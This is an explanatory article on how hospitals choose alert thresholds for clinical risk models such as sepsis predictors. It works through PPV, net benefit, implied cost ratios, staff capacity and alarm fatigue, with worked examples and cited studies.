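# Setting alert thresholds for clinical AI when missed cases and false alarms have unequal costs

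## What an alert threshold does, and why most alerts are false

An alert threshold is the risk score at or above which a hospital's software interrupts a nurse or doctor about a patient. Hospitals use this software to look for conditions that kill quickly and respond to early treatment, such as sepsis, cardiac arrest and heart attack. A statistical model calculates the score from data already in the patient's health record, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and updates it as new data arrive. The score doesn't determine when an alert should go out, so someone at the hospital or at the company that sold the model has to choose the threshold.

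The choice of threshold matters because the model scores patients so often. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems. The model gave every patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and the median patient received 11 scores at one site and 93 at another. A low threshold would page someone for a large share of those scores, while a high one would send few pages but let some patients become septic without any warning.

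A score is a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the patients who score 10% go on to have the event. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in the background at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, and they note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

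### Why hours or minutes matter

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, drugs to raise it. The early signs (a fast pulse, fever, confusion) are common to many illnesses, so hospitals want help spotting sepsis.

It is hard to measure how much delayed treatment harms patients with sepsis, because nobody can ethically withhold their antibiotics. In *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026) studied 29,647 adults at 67 Michigan hospitals. They counted antibiotics as timely if patients with low blood pressure received them within three hours of arrival and other patients within five. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, 18.9% of those with timely treatment died within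 30 days, compared with 21.0% of those with delayed treatment. If the delay caused the whole difference, it led to roughly one additional death for every 48 patients who waited.

The study is observational, so delay itself may not explain the worse outcomes. Patients with vague symptoms may both wait longer and be sicker in ways the records do not capture. Conlon and colleagues adjusted for presenting symptoms, which most earlier studies could not do, but they acknowledge that some confounding may remain. One would expect delay to harm patients with low blood pressure most, but the difference among them was only 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that their three-hour cut-off explains the small difference, because even the "delayed" patients in this group mostly got antibiotics fairly soon.

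The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues the main international guidelines, recommends antibiotics ideally within one hour for septic shock and for probable sepsis. For possible sepsis without shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests holding antibiotics back and watching the patient. It rates the evidence for all of these recommendations as very low certainty. So an alert can gain staff at most its lead time, which is the interval between the alert and either the event or the moment when staff would have recognised the problem themselves.

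Cardiac arrest leaves less time to act. The heart stops pumping blood, and brain damage begins within minutes unless someone starts chest compressions and, if the heart rhythm allows it, delivers an electric shock. Alert systems on hospital wards are meant to flag patients in the hours before an arrest. When someone phones emergency services, the arrest has often already happened, and the task is to recognise it during the call.

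### The arithmetic of a rare condition

An alert threshold sorts patients into four groups. Patients with the condition either trigger an alert (a true alert) or do not (a missed case), and patients without it either trigger an alert (a false alert) or correctly do not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, and the false-alert rate is one minus specificity. A threshold's operating point is the pair of its sensitivity and false-alert rate in a given population.

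Staff experience something else. They see alerts, and want to know how many of them are real. That share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Its inverse, the number needed to evaluate, is how many alerts someone must check to find one true case. PPV depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alert rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 300 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, a system whose alert threshold gives 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 240 of the cases and misses 60. It also flags 10% of the 9,700 patients without sepsis, producing 970 false alerts, so about four in five alerts are false. If only 150 patients had sepsis, the same system would produce 120 true alerts and 985 false ones, and about nine in ten alerts would be false.

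| | 300 cases in 10,000 | 150 cases in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 240 | 120 |
| Missed cases | 60 | 30 |
| False alerts | 970 | 985 |
| Correctly not flagged | 8,730 | 8,865 |
| PPV | 19.8% | 10.9% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 5.0 | 9.2 |

The number of true alerts halves, while the number of false alerts barely changes because few patients had sepsis to begin with. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 97.5% for half of the alerts in the first column to be true.

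The prevalence in the example is realistic. Wong and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of encounters overall, ranging from 2.2% to 7.1% between health systems. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the formula gives a PPV of 15% at the lowest prevalence and 38% at the highest. Nurses at two hospitals could therefore form quite different opinions of equally accurate systems.

Lowering the threshold finds more cases but also produces more false alerts. Suppose it raises sensitivity from 80% to 95% and cuts specificity from 90% to 75%. Among the 10,000 patients, 300 of whom have the condition, the system now flags 285 cases, 45 more than before, and false alerts rise from 970 to 2,425. Averaged over all alerts, staff check about 9.5 patients per case found. But the 45 additional cases come with 1,455 additional false alerts, or about 32 per case. Whether the lower threshold is better depends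 on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alert.

Research papers often report a different measure first, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC is useful for comparing models on the same patients, but it doesn't measure how a model performs at any one threshold. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, warn that a model with a high AUROC can still produce an excessive volume of alerts.

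AUROC also depends on who the non-cases are. In Dutta and colleagues' data, it was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and a model can easily rank a septic patient above someone with, for example, a sprained ankle.

### Scoring the same patient again and again

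The worked example scores each patient once. Real systems rescore patients every few minutes or every hour, and each new score is another chance for error. Suppose each score of a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alert is then about 10% after 11 scores and 61% after 93. Successive scores for one patient tend to be similar, so the real increase is smaller, but the chance still rises with repetition. Systems rescore patients because it also gives them more chances to catch true cases.

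*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measured the effect in intensive care. The researchers trained a model on US records, applied it to 40,132 admissions in Berlin, and chose a threshold that flagged 80% of the hourly scores in the six hours before sepsis began. At that threshold, each patient who never developed sepsis set off an average of 0.55 alerts per hour in Berlin and 0.25 in the US data. In a unit with 20 such patients, the Berlin rate would produce 11 false alerts an hour.

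After an alert, a system can be set to raise no more alerts for that patient for a fixed time, called a silencing period. This reduces the number of alerts but does little to improve their accuracy. A four-hour silencing period cut the Berlin rate to 0.14 per hour and the US rate to 0.06. Alerts for the Berlin patients who did develop sepsis fell in almost the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 per hour, so the remaining alerts were about as likely to be false as before.

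Two other terms come up often in this field because alert volumes are this high. Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly or less often after being exposed to many that needed no action. An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or not act on it, whether rightly or wrongly.

Repeated scoring also allows two ways to evaluate a model. Encounter-level evaluation assesses it once per hospital stay, by whether any score reached the threshold before the onset of sepsis. Prediction-level evaluation assesses every score separately, and counts one that reaches the threshold as correct only if sepsis follows within a set period, such as four hours.

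A patient might stay above the threshold for the 20 hours before sepsis begins, with a score every 15 minutes. At the encounter level, this is one true alert. At the prediction level with a four-hour horizon, it is 16 correct scores and 64 false ones. A patient who stays above the threshold for ten hours and never becomes septic counts as one false alert at the encounter level and 40 at the prediction level. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues used the same threshold for both methods and measured a PPV of 13% at the encounter level and 2% at the prediction level.

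The figure a hospital should use depends on what the alert is for. If the alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital should use the encounter-level figure. If it calls a nurse to the bedside immediately, the prediction-level figure is closer to what the nurse will find, though it can count early warnings as false alarms and doesn't account for any silencing period.

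Encounter-level evaluation is also flawed because it depends on a patient's highest score, which a longer stay raises by chance alone. In the Berlin data, when the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to cover about the same length of time as those of septic patients, the AUROC rose by 0.08 with no change to the model.

### What counts as a case

All these measures depend on knowing which patients had sepsis, but no laboratory test can settle this. Most recent research uses the Sepsis-3 criteria. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as suspected infection plus an acute rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. Software can apply the criteria to thousands of records, and usually counts an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered cultures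 and gave antibiotics.

This makes the label depend on what clinicians did. A septic patient whom nobody suspected or treated does not count as a case, so a model that also missed that patient loses no sensitivity. Wong and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. They also raise the opposite worry, that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which then help to classify the patient as a case and the alert as a success. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, which is some reassurance, although the older version had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals.

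Even researchers who all use Sepsis-3 can disagree about who has sepsis and when it began. The SOFA score changed in October 2025. When Zhu and colleagues applied the old and new versions to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection, about 10% were classified differently. The criteria also don't specify when sepsis starts. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tested three definitions of onset: the moment organ function worsens, the moment someone suspects infection, and whichever comes first. In one database, the number of cases ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the definition. The best of their three models under the least favourable definition had a lower AUROC than the worst model under the most favourable one. Much of that difference arose because each definition excluded a different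 set of patients as already septic on arrival.

Other organizations define sepsis for other purposes. Dutta and colleagues tested one model, trained on Sepsis-3 cases, against three definitions in the same 198,494 encounters. The PPVs are for thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
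| SEP-1 (Medicare and Medicaid) | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3. Sepsis-3's higher base rate is a large part of the reason, since more than twice as many cases meet its definition.

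Billing codes are a cheaper but less accurate source of labels. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared them with a review of patients' charts and found that the codes identified between 10.7% and 58.5% of severe sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. When a model is scored against billing codes, a correct alert for a patient whose sepsis was not coded counts as a false one.

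Physicians often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so their review is not a reliable standard for checking the other methods. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave 94 physicians, mostly intensive-care specialists, the same five written cases, which included each patient's outcome. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Those who felt strongly confident about the definitions agreed no better. The physicians used an older set of definitions, but much of their disagreement was over whether there was an infection and whether it had caused the organ failure. Both questions still require judgement under Sepsis-3.

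One case was a patient with suspected pneumonia, a history of heart failure, respiratory failure and shock. A third of the physicians called it septic shock, and 46% said it was not sepsis of any kind. The patient needed a doctor at the bedside either way, but an alert would be true or false depending on who reviewed the chart.

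## Turning unequal error costs into a threshold

Once a hospital has judged how much worse a missed case is than a false alert, it can use decision theory to turn that judgement into a threshold.

### The threshold probability

Suppose a patient's calibrated risk of sepsis is p. Let B be the benefit of sending an alert if the patient has sepsis, and H the harm of sending one if the patient does not. Both have to be in the same unit, such as deaths, days in hospital or dollars. An alert brings B with probability p and H with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than harm when

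pB > (1 − p)H

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the risk at which acting and not acting have equal expected cost. It depends only on the ratio of B to H. This cost ratio is the number of false alerts that together do as much harm as one missed case. A cost ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 9 gives 10%, and a ratio of 19 gives 5%.

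Pauker and Kassirer brought the rule into medicine in 1975, for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) argued that decision theory could set the cutoff for any test with a continuous result. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing and derived two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide. A false alert for a nurse to take a blood sample does little harm, so the risk threshold for that alert can be lower than for one that prompts a doctor to start antibiotics.

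B is easy to overestimate because it is the difference the alert makes, which is much less than the value of the patient's life. If delay caused the whole difference in deaths in the Michigan data on antibiotic timing, timely treatment saved about one patient in 48. Suppose a false alert did as much harm as a 1-in-1,000 chance of death (an invented figure). The threshold probability would be 4.6% if B were one forty-eighth of a life, but setting B to a whole life would lower it to 0.1%, and nearly every patient in the hospital would trigger an alert.

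The rule also requires that the probability of disease and the benefit of treating it be independent of each other. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that this fails when doctors define a disease by the very outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Their example is a repeat blood clot. A model that forecasts cardiac arrest, or organ failure from sepsis, raises the same difficulty, because successful treatment stops the predicted event from happening. For these situations they derive a different threshold, for the risk of the outcome without treatment:

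threshold = harm of treatment / relative reduction in risk

In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients and cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth giving to patients whose heart attack risk is at least 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. A hospital that gets better at treating a condition should therefore alert at a lower predicted risk, even if the model hasn't changed.

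### Why the extra alerts decide

Hospitals usually choose among a few candidate thresholds by estimating the results of each, and rarely derive one from a reliable probability. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 patients have sepsis. Threshold A has 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Threshold B is lower, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Threshold C is the lowest, with the 95% sensitivity and 75% specificity used earlier.

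| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Threshold C | Alert for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 180 | 240 | 285 | 300 |
| Missed cases | 120 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| False alerts | 388 | 970 | 2,425 | 9,700 |
| PPV | 31.7% | 19.8% | 10.5% | 3.0% |
| False alerts per true alert | 2.2 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 32.3 |
| Extra false alerts per extra case, compared with the column to the left | – | 9.7 | 32.3 | 485 |

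Moving from threshold A to threshold B finds 60 more cases and adds 582 false alerts, or 9.7 for each extra case. The move is worthwhile only if a missed case is worse than 9.7 false alerts.

The average number of false alerts per true alert is a poor guide to this choice. Suppose the hospital considers a missed case as bad as six false alerts. Threshold B produces about four false alerts per true one, which is within that limit, but threshold A already finds 180 of the 240 cases with far fewer false alerts per case. Measured in false alerts, the true alerts at threshold A are worth 6 × 180 = 1,080, and subtracting the 388 false alerts leaves 692. The same calculation for threshold B gives 1,440 − 970 = 470. The hospital should stay with threshold A, even though threshold B is better than having no alerts.

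This is the threshold-probability rule in another form. The choice between the two thresholds affects only the 642 patients whose scores lie between them. Of these patients, 60 have sepsis, so the group's average risk is 9.3%. A cost ratio of 9.7 corresponds to a threshold probability of 1/10.7, which is also 9.3%.

This distinction matters when explaining thresholds to clinicians. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) says that choosing a 10% threshold means being comfortable with nine false positives for each true positive. That is correct for a patient whose risk is exactly 10%. Most patients above the threshold have a higher risk, so a calibrated model should have a PPV well above 10%. If its PPV is only 10%, either the model overestimates risk or many of its alerts are for patients who should not have triggered one.

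### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin built a method for comparing models on this rule in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Its central quantity is net benefit. For N patients and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) equals H / B, so multiplying the number of false positives by it gives the equivalent number of true positives. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 true cases per 100 patients with no false positives.

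For the thresholds above, net benefit per 10,000 patients depends on the cost ratio as follows.

| | Cost ratio 6 (t = 14.3%) | Cost ratio 15 (t = 6.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold A | 115 | 154 |
| Threshold B | 78 | 175 |
| Threshold C | −119 | 123 |
| Alert for everyone | −1,317 | −347 |

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against a range of threshold probabilities and compares it with treating everyone and treating nobody. A model is worth using if its curve is highest across the whole range of thresholds that reasonable clinicians might choose. In the standard version, the model's cutoff changes with the threshold probability. An alert already installed in a hospital has a fixed cutoff, so the analyst varies only the weight on false alerts, as in the table.

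The harms of the two errors determine the threshold probability, and the curve then shows whether the model helps at that threshold. People often misuse the curve to choose the threshold, by finding the range where the model does well and recommending a cutoff there, which Vickers and colleagues call a fundamental misunderstanding.

Net benefit also exposes poor calibration, which the AUROC does not. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) derives the conditions on PPV and calibration under which one model has a higher net benefit than another. In the simplest case, which follows from the formula, net benefit is above zero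 only when PPV is higher than t. With an uncalibrated score, such as the Epic model's, a hospital must first find out what risk each score corresponds to among its own patients.

### The cost ratio hidden in the Youden index

Many studies avoid specifying costs by choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Researchers sometimes recommend the index because its formula contains neither costs nor prevalence. But every threshold is the best one for some cost ratio. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) worked out which ratio the Youden index implies.

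The Youden index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. When 3% of patients have sepsis, one point of sensitivity is 3 patients in 10,000 and one point of specificity is 97. Equal weighting therefore means accepting 97 extra false alerts to detect 3 extra cases, a cost ratio of 32.3. In general, the implied ratio is (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. For example, thresholds B and C both have a Youden index of 0.70, and the more sensitive of the two produces 32.3 more false alerts for each extra case it detects.

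The implied cost ratio changes with prevalence. If prevalence halved to 1.5%, the index would weight a missed case the same as about 66 false alerts, even though the harm from missing sepsis and the nursing time spent on a false alert had not changed. Smits doubts that an oncologist would consider missing lung cancer less serious in men than in women just because it is more common in men.

Smits objects to adopting the index's implied ratio by default, not to every use of the index. A high ratio may suit screening for a rare disease, when a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. A hospital might even decide that 32 false alerts per case is right for sepsis. When the costs are still unknown, as in the early development of a test, Smits recommends reporting the AUROC and choosing the cutoff later.

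### When staff cannot check every alert

The net-benefit formula counts the full benefit of every true alert, so it overstates the hospital's gain when nurses have time for only some of the alerts. Suppose staff can check 568 alerts, exactly the number threshold A produces. Threshold B, which is lower, produces 1,210. If staff check these in no particular order, they reach 47% of them and find about 113 cases, compared with 180 at threshold A. If they start with the highest scores and work down, they find the same 180 cases as at threshold A.

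Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated such limits for a less urgent task at Stanford Hospital. Their model predicted death within a year, and a high score would lead doctors to offer the patient a conversation about goals of care. The service admitted about nine patients a day. With time for one conversation a day, the hospital would get just under half the benefit of unlimited time, and with time for five it would get nearly all of it. The benefit fell to 66% of the maximum when they combined a limit of three a day with a 10% refusal rate and conversations that took two days on average to complete, so that some patients went home first.

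The simulation probably underestimates these losses, because only true positives counted toward its capacity limit. On a real ward, conversations with wrongly flagged patients would also take up capacity.

Limited staff capacity can also change which model is best. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used records from NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system that was considering replacing its rule-based alerts with a proprietary sepsis score. The paper found that when thresholds account for staff capacity, a model with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC. This is plausible because a ward that can act on only its highest-scoring patients gains nothing from better ranking among the rest.

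Some hospitals and researchers set the threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), which tests warnings of low blood pressure during surgery, compares warning policies under alert budgets of this kind. It notes that a budget is an operational constraint and not a net-benefit analysis, because nobody has specified the harm of a missed or unnecessary warning. A budget can still be checked against a cost ratio. If a hospital stops at threshold A for lack of staff but believes that a missed case is as bad as 15 false alerts, it is missing 60 cases that it considers worth the extra false alerts. That is a reason to add staff or find a first check of each alert that takes less staff time. At Stanford, Jung and colleagues found that following up missed patients after discharge, even with a 50% success rate, would do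 more good than making room for one more inpatient conversation a day.

### When clinicians have already acted

An alert has no benefit if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. If clinicians had already recognised half of the 60 extra cases flagged at threshold B, moving from threshold A to B would add 30 useful alerts for the same 582 false ones. The break-even cost ratio would double, from 9.7 to 19.4. It would rise slightly further if staff also lost time reading alerts about patients they were already treating.

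The share of cases already recognised can vary with the score. Patients with very high scores often look ill, so staff may already know about most of them, but they may overlook patients with middling scores. Suppose clinicians had already recognised 80% of the 180 cases found at threshold A but only 20% of the extra 60 found at threshold B. Threshold A would then give 36 useful alerts, with 10.8 false alerts for each, and lowering the threshold to B would add 48 more, with 12.1 false alerts for each. These two rates are now close together. A hospital with a cost ratio of 15 would want the lower threshold, and one with a ratio of 8 would want no alerts at all, although it would have chosen threshold A under the standard calculation.

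An alert counts as a true positive in sensitivity and PPV even if no one needed it. To find out whether alerts were needed, a hospital has to compare the time of each alert with the time when clinicians first acted.

### When false alerts reduce the response

The calculation so far also assumes that staff respond to alerts in the same way at every threshold. Suppose they act on 90% of alerts at threshold A but only 60% at threshold B, because the larger number of alerts tires them. They would then treat 162 patients with sepsis at threshold A and 144 at threshold B. They would also act on more false alerts at threshold B, 582 compared with 349. Threshold B is therefore worse at any cost ratio. To treat as many patients with sepsis as at threshold A, staff would have to act on at least 67.5% of alerts at threshold B.

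The example assumes that staff ignore true and false alerts equally often. If experienced nurses can recognize many false alerts at a glance, a 60% response rate might still include nearly all of the 240 true cases. A hospital therefore needs to know the response rate for true alerts, which the overall rate can overstate or understate.

Weather forecasters have worked on the same problem. Their standard rule, which Roulston and Smith (2004) start from in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, is to issue a warning when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. This threshold is the same as H / (H + B), since people pay for protection whether or not the storm comes. Roulston and Smith apply the rule to the fable by assuming that it costs $60 for six villagers to run up the hill and $600 to lose three sheep. The boy should then cry wolf when the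 probability of an attack exceeds 10%, and up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false.

Roulston and Smith then let compliance fall as the warning threshold falls. In their simplest version, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold. When protection costs very little relative to the loss, the best threshold is 58%, whereas the standard rule puts it near zero. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time, and they suggest imperfect compliance as a possible justification.

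Their more general model gives less support for very high thresholds on a hospital ward. Raising the threshold reduced expected cost substantially, sometimes by more than half, when confident forecasts were common and users were only moderately intolerant of false alarms. When confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, the reduction was below 5%, because users ignored all but near-certain warnings, which hardly ever came. Sepsis alerts seem closer to this second situation because sepsis prevalence and the alerts' PPV are both low. If so, a higher threshold would reduce expected cost only slightly, and the hospital would need a better model or an alert that demands less of its users.

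Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curve for convenience and say the true relationship is poorly understood. They add that it may depend on the number of recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time.

Rogers (2023), in *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, included physicians' adherence in a cost function for sepsis. The function adds the costs of missed cases and false alerts, with a false alert costing between 1/17 and 1/27 as much as a missed case. Those ratios correspond to threshold probabilities between 5.6% and 3.6%. With a model whose AUROC was 0.87, raising adherence from 50% to 100% increased the estimated annual savings to the US Medicare and Medicaid agency from $3 billion to $4 billion. The simulation varied adherence separately from the threshold, so it measures the value of adherence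 but not how many false alerts staff will tolerate before adherence drops.

### Different thresholds for different patients and times

Rogers also compared a single threshold with separate ones for 16 diagnostic categories, such as circulatory or digestive disease. With an AUROC of 0.9, a uniform target of 80% sensitivity saved an estimated $3.9 billion a year, the best single threshold $4.3 billion, and separate thresholds $4.6 billion. Separate thresholds helped more with a weaker model, saving $3.7 billion compared with $3 billion for the best single threshold. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from the records of 670 sepsis patients at one San Diego health system. Some of the researchers also hold equity in a company that develops predictive products.

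There are two reasons to vary a threshold between groups. The cost ratio may differ, for example because sepsis is more dangerous after a transplant, or the same score may correspond to a different risk of sepsis. Rogers applied one ROC curve to every category, so the optimisation favoured a higher sensitivity wherever sepsis was more common. A score calibrated within each category would already reflect how common sepsis is there. A single threshold probability would then have the same effect as separate thresholds, except where the harms differed.

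*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill, so the treatment threshold shifts as the patient improves or deteriorates. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's shorter deadline for patients in shock fits this reasoning. The same reasoning would support a lower alert threshold for patients with low blood pressure, though the Michigan data did not show that delay harmed these patients more than others.

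Hong, Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Is it Beneficial to Use Different Thresholds Over Time*, varied the threshold with the time remaining before sepsis began. Scores tend to be lower several hours before onset, so a fixed threshold misses early cases. They used records of 46,842 patients at a Korean hospital to set a separate threshold for each of the four hours before onset. These thresholds produced 456 more true positives than the fixed one in the last hour before onset and 29 more in the earliest hour.

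Hospitals could not use this method as it stands, because nobody knows in advance whether or when a patient will become septic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest keeping a single threshold and adding an explanatory message to the alert. Their evidence that the thresholds are better is also weak. They chose each threshold with the Youden index and do not report how many additional false alerts result. They compare net benefit at different threshold probabilities, which weight false alerts differently, so the higher values do not establish an improvement. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes the model.

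A workable version would depend on what staff know at the time, such as hours since admission, whether a nurse has just checked the patient, or how many people are on shift. It would also have to account for the option of alerting later. The basic rule compares an alert now with no alert ever, but a model that rescores patients every 15 minutes can wait for the next score. The benefit of alerting now is then only what the patient gains from being seen one score earlier, which for sepsis is usually small. If new data are likely to resolve the uncertainty soon, the threshold for an immediate alert should be higher than the basic rule gives. This argument does not apply to cardiac arrest, where 15 minutes is far too long to wait.

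### Who sets the costs, and how well anyone can measure them

Jung and colleagues used a randomised trial of palliative care to estimate health spending per patient. For suitable patients, they estimated $28,613 with the conversation and $37,085 without it. For unsuitable patients, they estimated $14,970 with it and $11,646 without it. The benefit of a true positive is therefore a saving of $8,472 and the harm of a false positive is $3,324 in extra spending, which gives a threshold probability of 28%.

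That threshold is sensitive to small errors, because both figures are small differences between large numbers. If each of the four amounts could be wrong by 10% in either direction, the threshold could be anywhere from 4% to 76%. That range is a worst case, since errors in the four amounts would probably be related. Jung and colleagues also say that spending is a stand-in, because the purpose of the conversation is to give patients the care they want.

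The choice of unit determines whose interests count. Rogers measured what sepsis costs the public payer, leaving out the value of lives saved and treating the cost of early antibiotics as negligible. The main comparison of savings uses a ratio of 20, which matches the maximum penalty for false alarms in a 2019 data-science competition. A nurse might count interrupted work and delays for other patients, and an infectious-disease specialist might count antibiotic resistance. Combining all of these into a single figure for the harm of a false alert requires a judgement about how to weigh them.

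Another way to set the threshold is to ask clinicians. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. Their earlier paper, *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), says that asking about common medical practice is a relatively straightforward way to set the exchange rate. That seems optimistic for alerts, because a urologist knows what a biopsy involves, but the harm of one more false alert depends on how many the nurse has already had that day. The meningitis paper finds no consensus on how best to determine treatment thresholds, and adds that clinicians and informed patients weigh the same risks differently.

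The question must also specify what counts as one alert. The University of Michigan's encounter-level PPV amounts to about 7 false alerts per true one, and its prediction-level PPV to about 49. A committee that would accept ten false alerts per true one could therefore approve or reject the same threshold depending on which figure it saw.

Patients' preferences can enter the calculation when a doctor and patient discuss treatment, and Djulbegovic and colleagues include a term for them. A hospital-wide alert fires before that discussion. It might benefit the patient it concerns, but much of the harm falls on staff and other patients. A vendor or data scientist can estimate how many true and false alerts each threshold will produce, but has no special authority to decide how many false alerts are acceptable for each case caught. The people responsible for patient care at the hospital should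 make that decision, and they need to hear from patients and from the nurses who will receive the alerts.

Clinicians do not have to agree on an exact cost ratio. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* points out that every cutoff implies a ratio, even if nobody can agree on one, and recommends checking that the implied ratio is not absurd. A hospital that uses threshold C instead of threshold B is acting as if a missed case were worse than 32 false alerts. Clinicians can say whether they believe that, even if they could not have come up with the figure themselves.

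A range for the cost ratio is often enough to choose a threshold. If everyone puts the ratio between 12 and 25, threshold B is the best of the three and no further debate is needed. If the range runs from 4 to 19, the choice between thresholds A and B depends on whether the ratio is above or below 9.7, and the committee can concentrate on that question.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests averaging performance over the plausible range when the exact costs are unknown. The average depends on the weighting. With equal weight on threshold probabilities from 5% to 20%, threshold A performs better by the equivalent of 25 true cases per 10,000 patients. If the equal weight is instead on the corresponding cost ratios, which run from 19 down to 4, the two thresholds are almost exactly tied.

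## Bedside monitor alarms: how false alarms change the response

Roulston and Smith had to assume a curve for how people's response falls as false alarms accumulate. For hospital staff, the closest thing to real data on this comes from bedside monitors, which track a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement crosses a set limit, so each limit is an alert threshold on one vital sign instead of on a risk score. Manufacturers and hospitals have tended to set these limits to miss as little as possible, and researchers have counted the resulting alarms since the 1980s.

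### How default limits produce alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for a month. They counted 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The hospital had already limited sound to the alarms it considered clinically important and displayed the rest as silent text messages.

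Unless a nurse changed the limits, every patient's monitor sounded an alarm if the heart rate went below 50 or above 130 beats a minute, or if oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen) fell below 90%. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135. Over a six-day stay, the monitor gave 15,433 alarms for the fast heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, an average of 211 an hour. The manufacturer's upper limit was 150, which would probably have prevented most of the heart-rate alarms. The hospital had lowered it to 130, and nobody raised it for this patient.

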